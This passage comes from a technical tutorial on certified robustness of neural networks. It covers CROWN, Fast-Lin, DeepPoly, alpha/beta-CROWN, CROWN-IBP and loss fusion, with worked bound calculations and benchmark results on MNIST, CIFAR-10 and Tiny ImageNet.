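Here $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. CROWN takes absolute values only in this last step, so contributions from different paths through the network can cancel first, whereas IBP takes them at every layer. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares the procedure to backpropagation, with a linear relaxation in place of the derivative at each step, and states that one pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

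In the small network from the previous section, both inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 3$ lies in $[1, 5]$ and $z_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 1$ lies in $[-1, 3]$. The first ReLU is stable. The second is unstable, with upper line $0.75(z_2 + 1)$ and, because 3 is greater than 1, lower line $z_2$. We first need the range of $p = h_1 - h_2$. The coefficient of $h_2$ is negative, so the upper bound on $p$ uses the lower line and the lower bound uses the upper line:

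$$p \le z_1 - z_2 = 2, \qquad p \ge z_1 - 0.75(z_2 + 1) = 0.25(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5 \ge 1.$$

So $p$ lies in $[1, 2]$, which is its exact range. The last ReLU is therefore stable, the margin is $m = 3 - h_1 + h_2$, and the backward pass from the margin gives

$$m \;\ge\; 3 - z_1 + z_2 = 3 - (x_1 + x_2 + 3) + (x_1 + x_2 + 1) = 1.$$

Both inputs cancel completely. The bound is the true minimum, where boxes gave −2 and the zonotope 0.25.

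CROWN is exact here because the lines happen to touch the ReLU at the points where $p$ is largest and smallest. The largest value occurs where $z_2$ is positive and the lower line coincides with the ReLU, and the smallest occurs at $z_2 = -1$, where the upper line meets it. In a larger network, some lines will differ from the ReLU at such points, and the errors accumulate over the layers.

### A backward pass for every layer

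The two lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN needs a range for every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin. Interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges for the first layer. CROWN then runs a backward pass from each second-layer neuron to the input, as we did for $p$. The resulting ranges determine the lines used in the third layer's passes, and so on. Looser ranges would take less computation but would loosen all later bounds. In the example, the last ReLU would have been unstable if we had used the box's range of $[-2, 5]$ for $p$.

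The pseudocode in *Certified but Private* (2026) shows the structure as two nested loops, one moving forward over the layers and the other going back from each layer to the input. The cost follows from counting multiplications in a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons:

- An ordinary forward pass multiplies a vector by $L$ matrices of size $n \times n$, which takes $Ln^2$ multiplications.
- A backward pass from one neuron in layer $k$ takes about $kn^2$. The layer has $n$ neurons and each needs a lower and an upper bound, so the whole layer takes $2kn^3$.
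- Adding this up for $k = 1, \dots, L$ gives $L(L+1)n^3$, or roughly $L^2 n^3$.

This matches the order of growth that Zhang and colleagues state in their 2018 paper. One forward pass takes on the order of $Ln^2$ operations, so full CROWN takes about as much computation as $Ln$ forward passes, or around 7,000 per image for seven layers of 1,024 neurons. Very little of this computation goes to the margins, since a problem with ten classes needs only nine backward passes from the output.

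Implementations can avoid some of this work. For example, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that computes interval bounds first and starts an inner backward pass only where it finds unstable neurons. This saves the most work on networks with few unstable neurons.

The backward pass also needs a lot of memory. Starting from all the neurons of one layer, it produces a matrix with a coefficient for every pair of neurons in that layer and the layer it has reached. This is especially a problem for convolutional networks, which normally save memory by applying the same few small filters at every position in the image. ReLUs at different positions have different ranges and therefore different lines, so after one relaxation step the coefficients no longer repeat from position to position. A layer with 32 channels of 32 by 32 values has 32,768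 neurons. A full coefficient matrix between two such layers has over a billion entries and takes about 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, for one image and one of the two bounds. Many entries are zero because each neuron depends on only a patch of the image, but this saves memory only if the program is written to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues measured more than 12 gigabytes for a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. Memory remains a problem on current hardware. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) identifies it as the bottleneck, because the weights and coefficient matrices have to fit on one accelerator.

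Lyu and colleagues propose saving time and memory by stopping the backward pass after a fixed number of layers and substituting the linear bounds already computed for the layer it has reached. If it stops after one layer, time and memory grow linearly with the size of the network, but the bounds are generally looser because fewer terms can cancel. Another shortcut, CROWN-IBP, uses interval arithmetic to compute the ranges of the inner layers and runs the backward pass only from the output.

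### Fast-Lin, the convex polytope and DeepPoly

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, the algorithm that CROWN extends. Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope, $\alpha = u/(u - l)$. DeepZ uses the same parallel lines, and on the small network Fast-Lin gives the same bounds as the zonotope. Equal slopes save time because one set of coefficients gives both the lower and the upper bound.

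Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on fully connected networks, using binary search to find the largest radius that each method could certify around each of 100 test images. On a four-layer MNIST network, the average $\ell_\infty$ radius rose from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN, a gain of 21%. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 26%. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin, depending on the network and the norm.

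Both radii are at most a tenth of the smallest radius normally used on MNIST. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, an attack on the same four-layer network needed an average change of 0.13 to make it predict a randomly chosen wrong class, 13 times the radius that CROWN could certify. The gap grows with depth. For Fast-Lin, the attack distance was about 4 times the certified radius with two layers, 7 times with three and 16 times with four. Some of the gap may be due to the attack, which does not always find the nearest adversarial example. But on networks with only 20 neurons per layer, where the complete solver Reluplex could find the exact distance, that distance was still 2.5 to 3 times Fast-Lin's radius.

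Wong and Kolter used linear programming to derive the same bounds as Fast-Lin. They describe an unstable ReLU by three inequalities instead of two lines: the output is at least zero, at least $z$, and at most the upper line. These inequalities define a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph over the range of $z$. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle produces a convex set, called the convex outer adversarial polytope, that contains every output the network can give for inputs in the box. Finding the smallest margin in this set is a linear programme with variables for all the neurons in the network.

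Solving such a programme for every image and class would be far too slow. Wong and Kolter use the dual programme, a second optimisation problem where every permitted solution gives a lower bound on the answer to the first. They show that one backward pass through a slightly modified network computes such a solution, with one free number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU. They fix $\alpha$ at $u/(u - l)$. Weng and colleagues note that their procedure for computing the layers' bounds is identical, although they derived it differently and chose the slope for speed.

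DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) computes much the same bounds using abstract interpretation. Its abstract domain stores an interval for each neuron, plus one lower and one upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. The analyser substitutes these linear bounds backward to the input. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) groups DeepPoly, CROWN and the convex polytope as "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis".

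### Better slopes and split neurons

Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can search for good values. Xu and colleagues do this with gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. In the small network, with $\alpha$ as the slope of the second ReLU's lower line, the backward pass gives

$$m \;\ge\; 3 - z_1 + \alpha z_2 = (\alpha - 1)(x_1 + x_2) + \alpha \;\ge\; 3\alpha - 2.$$

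Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives a bound of 0.25. The bound rises with $\alpha$, so gradient ascent moves the slope up to 1, where the bound is exact. If the inner ranges stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear programme. But α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes in the passes that compute those ranges, so its bound can be tighter than that of a linear programme that takes the ranges as given.

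Better slopes cannot remove the error of the triangle relaxation itself. On a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.0309 with Fast-Lin. Solving a linear programme for every neuron raised it only to 0.0319, while the true average was 0.0777. A verifier has to split unstable neurons into cases with branch and bound to close such gaps.

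Ordinary CROWN makes poor use of a split because it does not restrict the inputs to those that satisfy the split condition. Suppose we split the small network into the cases $z_2 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \le 0$. In the negative case, CROWN sets $h_2$ to zero, so the margin is $3 - z_1 = -(x_1 + x_2)$. It then minimises this over the whole input box and gets −2. But the case allows only inputs with $x_1 + x_2 \le -1$, for which the margin is at least 1.

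Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the condition back with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\beta \ge 0$ that multiplies the constraint. Since $z_2$ is never positive in this case, adding $\beta z_2$ can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

$$m \;\ge\; 3 - z_1 + \beta z_2 = (\beta - 1)(x_1 + x_2) + \beta.$$

With $\beta = 0$ the bound is still −2, and with $\beta = 1$ it is exactly 1. In a real network, every split neuron gets its own multiplier, and gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers along with the slopes. The multipliers also help the verifier detect and drop cases that no input satisfies. Earlier verifiers handled the split conditions with a linear programming solver. Xu and colleagues had reported a speedup of about 30 times over a basic solver of that kind, while still using linear programming occasionally. Wang and colleagues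 report speedups of up to three orders of magnitude.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both techniques with branch and bound. It won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2024. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), it now supports residual and recurrent networks and Transformers as well as convolutional ones. It is used to check networks after training, because every step of gradient ascent requires more backward passes, which is practical for a test set but not for every image in every pass through the training data.

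### Training on the polytope bound

Wong and Kolter trained networks on the certified loss that this bound gives. For each training example, they computed the ranges of all the layers and then ran the backward pass for every wrong class. The gradient also flowed through the computation of the ranges. They tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), HAR (motion-sensor recordings of human activities) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

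| Data, radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, polytope training (%) | Certified accuracy, polytope training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.93 | 98.20 | 94.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 90.64 | 78.27 | 65.47 |
| HAR, 0.05 | 95.05 | 92.20 | 78.10 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 83.99 | 79.62 | 59.33 |

For SVHN, the paper's text implies a slightly lower certified accuracy of 57.91%. With ordinary training, the same bound certified no examples on any dataset except HAR, where the network has a single hidden layer and the certified accuracy was 18.44%.

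The image networks had only two convolutional layers, but training the MNIST network still took hundreds of times as much computation as ordinary training. To find the ranges, Wong and Kolter had to send one vector through the network for each input value and another for each unstable neuron. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Metzen and colleagues replaced these with a small number of random vectors.

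The term $\|a\|_1$ takes the most computation because it needs all the coefficients of every neuron. Suppose the entries of a random vector $r$ follow independent standard Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped with very heavy tails. Then $a^\top r$ also follows a Cauchy distribution, whose width $\|a\|_1$ equals the median of $|a^\top r|$. So we can estimate $\|a\|_1$ without computing $a$ itself by drawing, say, 50 random vectors and taking the median of the absolute values of their products with $a$. A similar method estimates the terms that come from the unstable ReLUs. Sending the random vectors forward through the relaxed network gives all the products for a layer. This relies on the fixed slope $u/(u - l)$, which makes the relaxed network the same linear map for every neuron we want to bound. With CROWN's adaptive slopes, the lines depend on the signs of the coefficients, so the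 shortcut does not apply directly.

The number of passes no longer depends on the size of the network, so the total computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units instead of quadratically. However, the training loss is only an estimate of the bound and may fall below the true worst-case loss. This doesn't affect the final certificate, because the program can compute the exact bound at test time, when it doesn't have to store gradients. On the small MNIST network, certified accuracy was only slightly lower with 50 random vectors (95.01%) than with exact bounds during training (95.52%).

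Wong and colleagues could now train residual networks with over 100,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10. These are the best certified accuracies they list for single networks:

| Benchmark, radius | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | large convolutional | 98.92 | 96.33 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small convolutional | 85.13 | 56.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | residual | 68.28 | 53.89 |
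| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | residual | 28.67 | 21.78 |

The best earlier certified accuracy at 2/255 was 20%. The method did poorly at the larger radii, and the CIFAR-10 network trained for 8/255 misclassified more than 70% of the unaltered images. More capacity did not reliably help. At 8/255, a convolutional network with ten times as many hidden units as the small one had a certified accuracy of 16.57%, compared with 20.75% for the small one. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which penalises the size of the coefficients in proportion to the radius and drives many filters to zero.

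To recover some accuracy, they trained cascades, in which each new network learns only from the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a cascade of residual networks raised the reported certified accuracy from 53.89% to 63.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 68.28% to 64.07%. However, the higher figure does not carry the same guarantee if the cascade answers with the first network that can certify its input. Suppose the first network cannot certify an image but the second certifies it as the correct class. An attacker may be able to change the image slightly so that the first network certifies it as the wrong class. The cascade would then give the wrong answer, even though the original image counts as certified.

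## CROWN-IBP and the stabilisation of training

Full CROWN is too slow for training, while interval bounds are fast but too loose early in training to guide learning. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, computes the bounds on intermediate layers with interval arithmetic and the bounds on the output margins with a single CROWN backward pass.

### Two passes and a changing mix

For each training image, the algorithm has four steps:

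1. IBP runs forward through the network and stores a lower and an upper bound for the input of every ReLU. At the last layer it also gives a guaranteed margin $\underline{m}_i^{\mathrm{IBP}}$ over each wrong class.
2. The stored ranges determine the two lines that enclose each unstable ReLU.
3. CROWN works backward from the margins to the image, which gives a second set of guaranteed margins, $\underline{m}_i^{\mathrm{C}}$.
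4. The certified loss uses a weighted average of the two, and the ordinary loss enters with weight $\kappa$ as in the IBP recipe:

$$\kappa\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\left[(1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_i^{\mathrm{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_i^{\mathrm{C}}\right]}\Big).$$

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the certified loss is sound for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The average is never tighter than the better of the two bounds. Its purpose is to move training gradually from one bound to the other.

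Normally $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 while the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the CROWN and IBP margins as the radius grew during training of one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. CROWN's margins were much better at first, but the difference shrank almost to zero as the networks adapted to interval bounds. Once $\beta$ reaches 0, training is plain IBP and no longer needs the backward bounding pass.

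Zhang and colleagues dropped the linear bounds before the end of training because they found that these bounds restrict the weights too much at large radii. They trained a four-layer MNIST network with the random-vector version of Wong and Kolter's method while increasing the radius from 0 to 0.3. The norm of the second layer's weights did not grow, and it began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, when the verified error also started to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing. They made an exception for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where training on linear bounds had already beaten IBP, and kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout.

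### The example network

The small network from the previous sections has $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 3$, $z_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 1$, $p = h_1 - h_2$ and margin $m = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(p)$. The interval pass puts $z_1$ in $[1, 5]$, $z_2$ in $[-1, 3]$ and $p$ in $[-2, 5]$. The last ReLU looks unstable because this interval for $p$ contains zero, but it is stable because the true range of $p$ is $[1, 2]$.

The backward pass starts at the margin. The coefficient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ is negative, so we need the upper line, which is $\tfrac{5}{7}(p + 2)$:

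$$m \;\ge\; 3 - \tfrac{5}{7}(p + 2) = \tfrac{11}{7} - \tfrac{5}{7}h_1 + \tfrac{5}{7}h_2.$$

The first ReLU is stable, so $h_1 = z_1$. The coefficient of $h_2$ is positive, so we need its lower line, which is $z_2$ under CROWN's adaptive choice:

$$m \;\ge\; \tfrac{11}{7} - \tfrac{5}{7}(z_1 - z_2) = \tfrac{11}{7} - \tfrac{10}{7} = \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

Plain intervals give a lower bound of only −2 on the margin, while full CROWN gives 1. CROWN-IBP still proves robustness here because the inputs cancel in $z_1 - z_2$. Its remaining error comes entirely from the loose range for $p$.

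The tighter bound also gives better guidance about which weights to change. Lowering the constant in $z_1$ to 2.5 raises the true margin, and lowering its weight on $x_1$ to 0.5 reduces the margin, but the interval bound rose equally after both changes. The CROWN-IBP bound moves in the right direction both times, rising from 1/7 to 3/7 after the first change and falling to 0 after the second.

### Why the cost depends on the number of classes

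A forward pass through $L$ layers of $n$ neurons takes about $Ln^2$ multiplications. The backward pass multiplies by the same weight matrices, but with a separate row of coefficients for each margin, because the signs of the coefficients determine which line replaces each ReLU. With $K$ classes there are $K - 1$ margins, so the backward pass takes about $(K-1)Ln^2$ multiplications, the same as $K - 1$ forward passes.

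With ten classes, this requires nine passes plus two for the intervals, compared with about 7,000 for full CROWN in the earlier estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP training, partly because the backward pass runs only during the ramp-up.

Memory use falls for the same reason. For a convolutional layer with 32,768 neurons, nine rows of coefficients take about 1.2 megabytes per image, compared with the 4.3 gigabytes we found for a full matrix between two such layers. Because the pass starts from a small final layer, it can also use a standard transposed convolution to go back through each convolutional layer, without writing the filters out as a large matrix.

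### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN-IBP on the architectures that Gowal and colleagues had used for IBP, and also reran IBP. They tried three schedules for $\kappa$. The table gives the run with the highest certified accuracy for each method on the largest architecture, with error rates converted to accuracies.

| Benchmark, radius | IBP, clean accuracy (%) | IBP, certified accuracy (%) | CROWN-IBP, clean accuracy (%) | CROWN-IBP, certified accuracy (%) |
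|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92 | 97.25 | 98.83 | 97.76 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.88 | 91.53 | 98.18 | 92.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.78 | 44.81 | 71.52 | 53.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.57 | 29.19 | 45.98 | 33.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 31.03 | 21.88 | 33.94 | 23.20 |

The most often quoted comparisons use verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy, and take the IBP figures from Gowal and colleagues. CROWN-IBP reduced verified error from 8.21% to 7.02% on MNIST at 0.3, and from 55.88% to 46.03% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

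The second drop, of nearly ten points, is partly due to the verifier. Zhang and colleagues checked the CROWN-IBP network with CROWN-IBP bounds, whereas the IBP figure comes from interval bounds alone. When Gowal and colleagues used a complete verifier on their own network, its verified error was 49.98%, which leaves a gap of about four points. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy of 53.97% is also almost the same as the 53.89% that Wong and colleagues reached with linear bounds, although its clean accuracy was three points higher.

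At 8/255, CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 66.94%. The IBP paper reports 68.44%, only 1.5 points higher, but Gowal and colleagues told Zhang's group that they had needed an extra adversarial training loss, computed with PGD, to reach it. Without that loss, IBP's error was 73.52% with interval bounds, or 72.91% with a complete verifier. The CROWN-IBP network was trained without an adversarial loss and verified with interval bounds, so 73.52% is the fair comparison. Zhang's group reduced that error to 70.81% by decaying the learning rate later and letting $\kappa$ fall to 0, which leaves CROWN-IBP ahead by 3.9 points.

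The choice of $\kappa$ also affects comparisons of clean accuracy. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues trained many networks with different schedules for $\kappa$ and plotted clean accuracy against certified accuracy. At a certified accuracy of 30%, CROWN-IBP had a clean accuracy of about 55%, compared with 45% for IBP.

### Stability across architectures

To test stability on more than one carefully tuned network, Zhang and colleagues trained 18 architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, all small enough for a single graphics card. They varied the length of the ramp-up from 10 to 60 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10. They also used three schedules for $\kappa$, and reported the best, median and worst network in each group.

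The table shows some of these groups with the longest ramp-up. In the last row, $\kappa$ fell from 1 to 0.5. In the other rows it stayed at 0, so the ordinary loss did not help steady training.

| Group of networks, radius | IBP: best / median / worst certified accuracy (%) | CROWN-IBP: best / median / worst certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 medium, 0.3 | 89.57 / 89.17 / 88.01 | 92.54 / 91.53 / 91.43 |
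| MNIST, 10 small, 0.4 | 83.28 / 81.11 / 62.58 | 84.62 / 81.43 / 75.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 medium, 2/255 | 44.53 / 43.59 / 41.46 | 50.43 / 49.17 / 47.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 small, 8/255 | 27.93 / 26.66 / 26.12 | 28.72 / 27.85 / 26.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 medium, 8/255 | 25.16 / 24.41 / 2.07 | 26.52 / 25.31 / 23.34 |

The benefit of CROWN-IBP is clearest when comparing the worst networks from each method. One medium CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP ended with almost no certified accuracy, while every CROWN-IBP network in that group stayed above 23%. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, even the worst medium CROWN-IBP network beat the best IBP one. IBP also failed to converge reliably on all architectures when the ramp-up was short and $\kappa$ was 0.

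The advantage is not universal, although Zhang and colleagues call it consistent. With small CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, it is about a point or less. With small MNIST networks at 0.4, IBP's best network was slightly ahead under one of the $\kappa$ schedules, at 83.90% against 83.78%. Random variation between runs is a smaller concern, because the standard deviation of the verified error stayed below one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues trained ten of the MNIST architectures five times each with CROWN-IBP.

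At small radii on MNIST, overfitting was a bigger problem than instability, and a shorter ramp-up improved the results. At a radius of 0.1, one CROWN-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 99.99% on the training images but only 94.37% on the test images. A small penalty on the absolute size of the weights lowered the training figure to 99.02% and raised the test figure to 96.40%.

### Loss fusion

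Nine backward rows are practical to compute, but Tiny ImageNet needs 199 and ImageNet 999. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) removed this dependence on the number of classes with a technique called loss fusion. Loss fusion is part of their software library auto_LiRPA, which computes CROWN-style bounds for almost any network.

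The library treats a network as a graph of operations, much as training software does when it computes gradients. Each type of operation has a rule for turning linear bounds on its output into linear bounds on its inputs. If several later operations use the same value, as with shortcut connections, the library adds the coefficients from all of them before continuing backward. Users therefore no longer have to derive the bounds by hand for each new architecture.

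Since the loss is also an operation in the graph, the program can bound it directly. Cross-entropy is $\log S$, with

$$S = 1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}.$$

We need an upper bound on $S$ (the paper's text mistakenly calls it a lower bound). If the margin $m_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the convex curve $e^{-m_i}$ lies below the line joining its endpoints. Adding these lines gives one linear function of all the margins. The backward pass then starts from a single number instead of $K - 1$ margins, so it carries only one row of coefficients. The computation still grows with the size of the network, but no longer has an extra factor of $K$.

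Fusion can also tighten the loss, because it takes into account that the margins depend on the same input. Suppose there are two wrong classes with margins $s$ and $1 - s$, where $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Each margin can be as low as 0, so the usual method gives $S \le 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ and a loss of 1.10. No input makes both margins 0 at once. With fusion, the line above $e^{-m}$ is $1 - 0.632m$, and the sum of the two lines depends only on the sum of the margins, which is always 1:

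$$S \;\le\; 3 - 0.632\,(s + 1 - s) = 2.368.$$

The loss is then at most 0.86, which is its exact maximum in this example.

Xu and colleagues proved that the fused bound is never looser than the unfused one if both methods start from the same ranges for the margins. In training, however, those ranges come from interval arithmetic, because computing them with CROWN would again require the $K - 1$ rows. The theorem therefore does not imply that fusion is tighter than the original CROWN-IBP, which bounds the margins separately.

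The choice of lower line for the ReLU also affects CROWN-IBP's bounds. Xu and colleagues note that a slope of 0 makes the relaxation provably at least as tight as IBP and can be used with loss fusion. This avoids cases where CROWN is looser than IBP, but it can also discard useful cancellation. In the small network, a slope of 0 for $h_2$ lowers CROWN-IBP's guaranteed margin from 1/7 to −2, the same as IBP's.

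With fusion, training took about three to five times as long as ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Without it, training ran out of memory for all four architectures that Xu and colleagues tried on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives their best certified results, again converted from error rates.

| Benchmark, radius | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
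| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 with batch normalisation | 46.29 | 33.38 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide ResNet | 27.82 | 15.86 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide ResNet | 16.23 | 8.73 |

On the same networks, plain IBP had a certified accuracy of 30.44% on CIFAR-10 and 14.85% on Tiny ImageNet. Loss fusion made CROWN-IBP possible with many classes, but CROWN-IBP outperformed plain IBP by only about one percentage point on Tiny ImageNet.

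### Exploding bounds and dead neurons

CROWN-IBP made training more stable but still needed a long schedule. On CIFAR-10, the original experiments used 3,200 epochs, and Xu and colleagues used 2,000, including 900 for warm-up and ramp-up. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) identified two reasons why IBP needs such a slow start.

The first is the explosion of the intervals at initialisation, which Gowal and colleagues had already blamed. Its speed can be calculated. If each neuron has $n$ inputs and random weights that are symmetric around zero, an affine layer multiplies the average width of the intervals by $n\,\mathbb{E}|W|$, and the ReLU halves it. To see why, note that an interval and its mirror image around zero are equally likely, and the ReLU keeps exactly one full width out of the two. The average width $\Delta_k$ at layer $k$ therefore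 grows by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_k)}{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{k-1})} = \frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|.$$

Shi and colleagues call this ratio the difference gain. With the common Xavier initialisation it is $\sqrt{n}/4$, or about 45 for the fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs in their network. They draw the weights from a normal distribution instead, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}.$$

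For a normal distribution, $\mathbb{E}|W| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the gain is 1 and the average width stays constant from layer to layer. But such small weights also shrink the ordinary signal, which can slow learning while the radius is still small.

The second problem is that too many ReLUs become inactive. If the upper bound of a neuron's input is below zero, its output is zero over the whole box, so its output interval has no width. Training can therefore tighten the bounds easily by making neurons inactive. But an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the classification of that image and passes no gradient back, so the network loses capacity. A shorter ramp-up made this problem worse.

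Batch normalisation is the main remedy for the imbalance. It shifts and rescales each neuron's input using the mean and variance over a batch of unperturbed training images. This moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, so fewer neurons start out far on the inactive side. Earlier certified networks had used batch normalisation in only some layers, but Shi and colleagues put it after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the output. Because batch normalisation rescales the signal, it also weakens the effect of the new initialisation, although they report that some effect remains.

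Two extra loss terms address the same problems during the ramp-up. For $q$ hidden layers, the tightness term is

$$\frac{1}{\tau q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tau - \frac{\hat{\mathbb{E}}(\Delta_0)}{\hat{\mathbb{E}}(\Delta_k)}\right),$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over the batch and $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets the tolerance. With $\tau = 0.5$, for example, a layer adds to the loss only if its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input. The balance term compares how much the active and the inactive neurons contribute to the mean and variance of the interval centres in each layer, and penalises ratios outside the range from $\tau$ to $1/\tau$. The weight of both terms falls to zero as the radius reaches its target, so the final phase minimises only the certified loss.

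Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately with CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each network trained for 160 epochs, 80 of them for the ramp-up, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 42.92 | 30.57 |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 42.79 | 30.79 |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 46.20 | 32.99 |
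| … plus new initialisation | 45.41 | 32.37 |
| … plus both loss terms, old initialisation | 47.55 | 33.66 |
| … plus both loss terms and new initialisation | 48.28 | 34.42 |

Full batch normalisation accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained in certified accuracy, nearly all of it from the single fully connected layer that earlier networks had left unnormalised. The new initialisation did not help on its own, but added about 0.8 points when combined with the two loss terms. Shi and colleagues say it is more useful in deeper networks, where the intervals can explode over more layers.

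### Shorter schedules

The best of the five runs reached a certified accuracy of 34.97% (a verified error of 65.03%) after 160 epochs, compared with 33.38% after 2,000 epochs for Xu and colleagues. On Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy was 17.64% after 80 epochs, compared with 15.86% after 800 for Xu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues estimate that their method reduces the total computation for training by a factor of 20 to 60 compared with earlier methods on the same type of architecture.

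Plain IBP with full batch normalisation also did well on the short schedule. It reached 32.99% on CIFAR-10, close to the earlier 2,000-epoch result, and 17.16% on Tiny ImageNet, better than the 800-epoch result. So the new initialisation and loss terms explain only part of the improvement over the older work.

CROWN-IBP with loss fusion did worse than plain IBP on the short CIFAR-10 schedule, at 30.33%, even with full batch normalisation. This reverses the order found in the earlier experiments. Shi and colleagues did not run the version without fusion because they thought it needed too much computation, so the reversal may come from fusion rather than from linear bounds.

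Kaulen and colleagues write that all leading methods now use the regularisation terms of Shi and colleagues, while other recent work has treated the gradual changes in $\kappa$ and $\beta$ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues still included the start and end values of both in their automated search, in case earlier researchers had dropped the gradual changes too soon.

### When IBP training provably converges

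The evidence above is experimental and does not guarantee that IBP training will succeed. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proof of convergence, for a much simpler case. The network has two layers and two classes, and training changes only the first layer. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof also requires that the allowed changes to the inputs cannot make any two training inputs multiples of each other.

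Under these conditions, if the radius is small enough and the hidden layer wide enough, training reaches zero robust error on the training set with high probability. Interval bounds then certify every training image, so their looseness no longer leaves robust training images uncertified.

The permitted radius is extremely small. For $d$ input values and $n$ training images, one of the limits in the theorem is proportional to

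$$\frac{\delta^2 \lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}\, n^3},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $\lambda_0$ depends on the training data. With the size of CIFAR-10, the denominator is about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$. Since $\lambda_0$ can be at most a few thousand for such images, the limit is many orders of magnitude below 1/255 unless the theorem's unstated constant is enormous.

Above the limit, the theorem does not guarantee convergence however wide the network is, whereas comparable results for ordinary training need only a wide enough network. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible limitation of IBP, but it could also be a limitation of the proof, since failing to prove convergence does not show that training fails.

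## Why looser bounds often train better networks

CROWN's bounds are usually much tighter than interval bounds, but on the IBP-trained MNIST network mentioned earlier, CROWN certified far fewer images than interval bounds did at a radius of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues found that this gap depends heavily on the radius. At 0.1, the verified error was 5.83% with interval bounds and 7.05% with CROWN. At 0.4, it was 16.76% with interval bounds and 99.57% with CROWN. On CIFAR-10, CROWN's error was about 2 percentage points higher at 2/255 and 9 points higher at 8/255.

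### Networks adapt to their training bound

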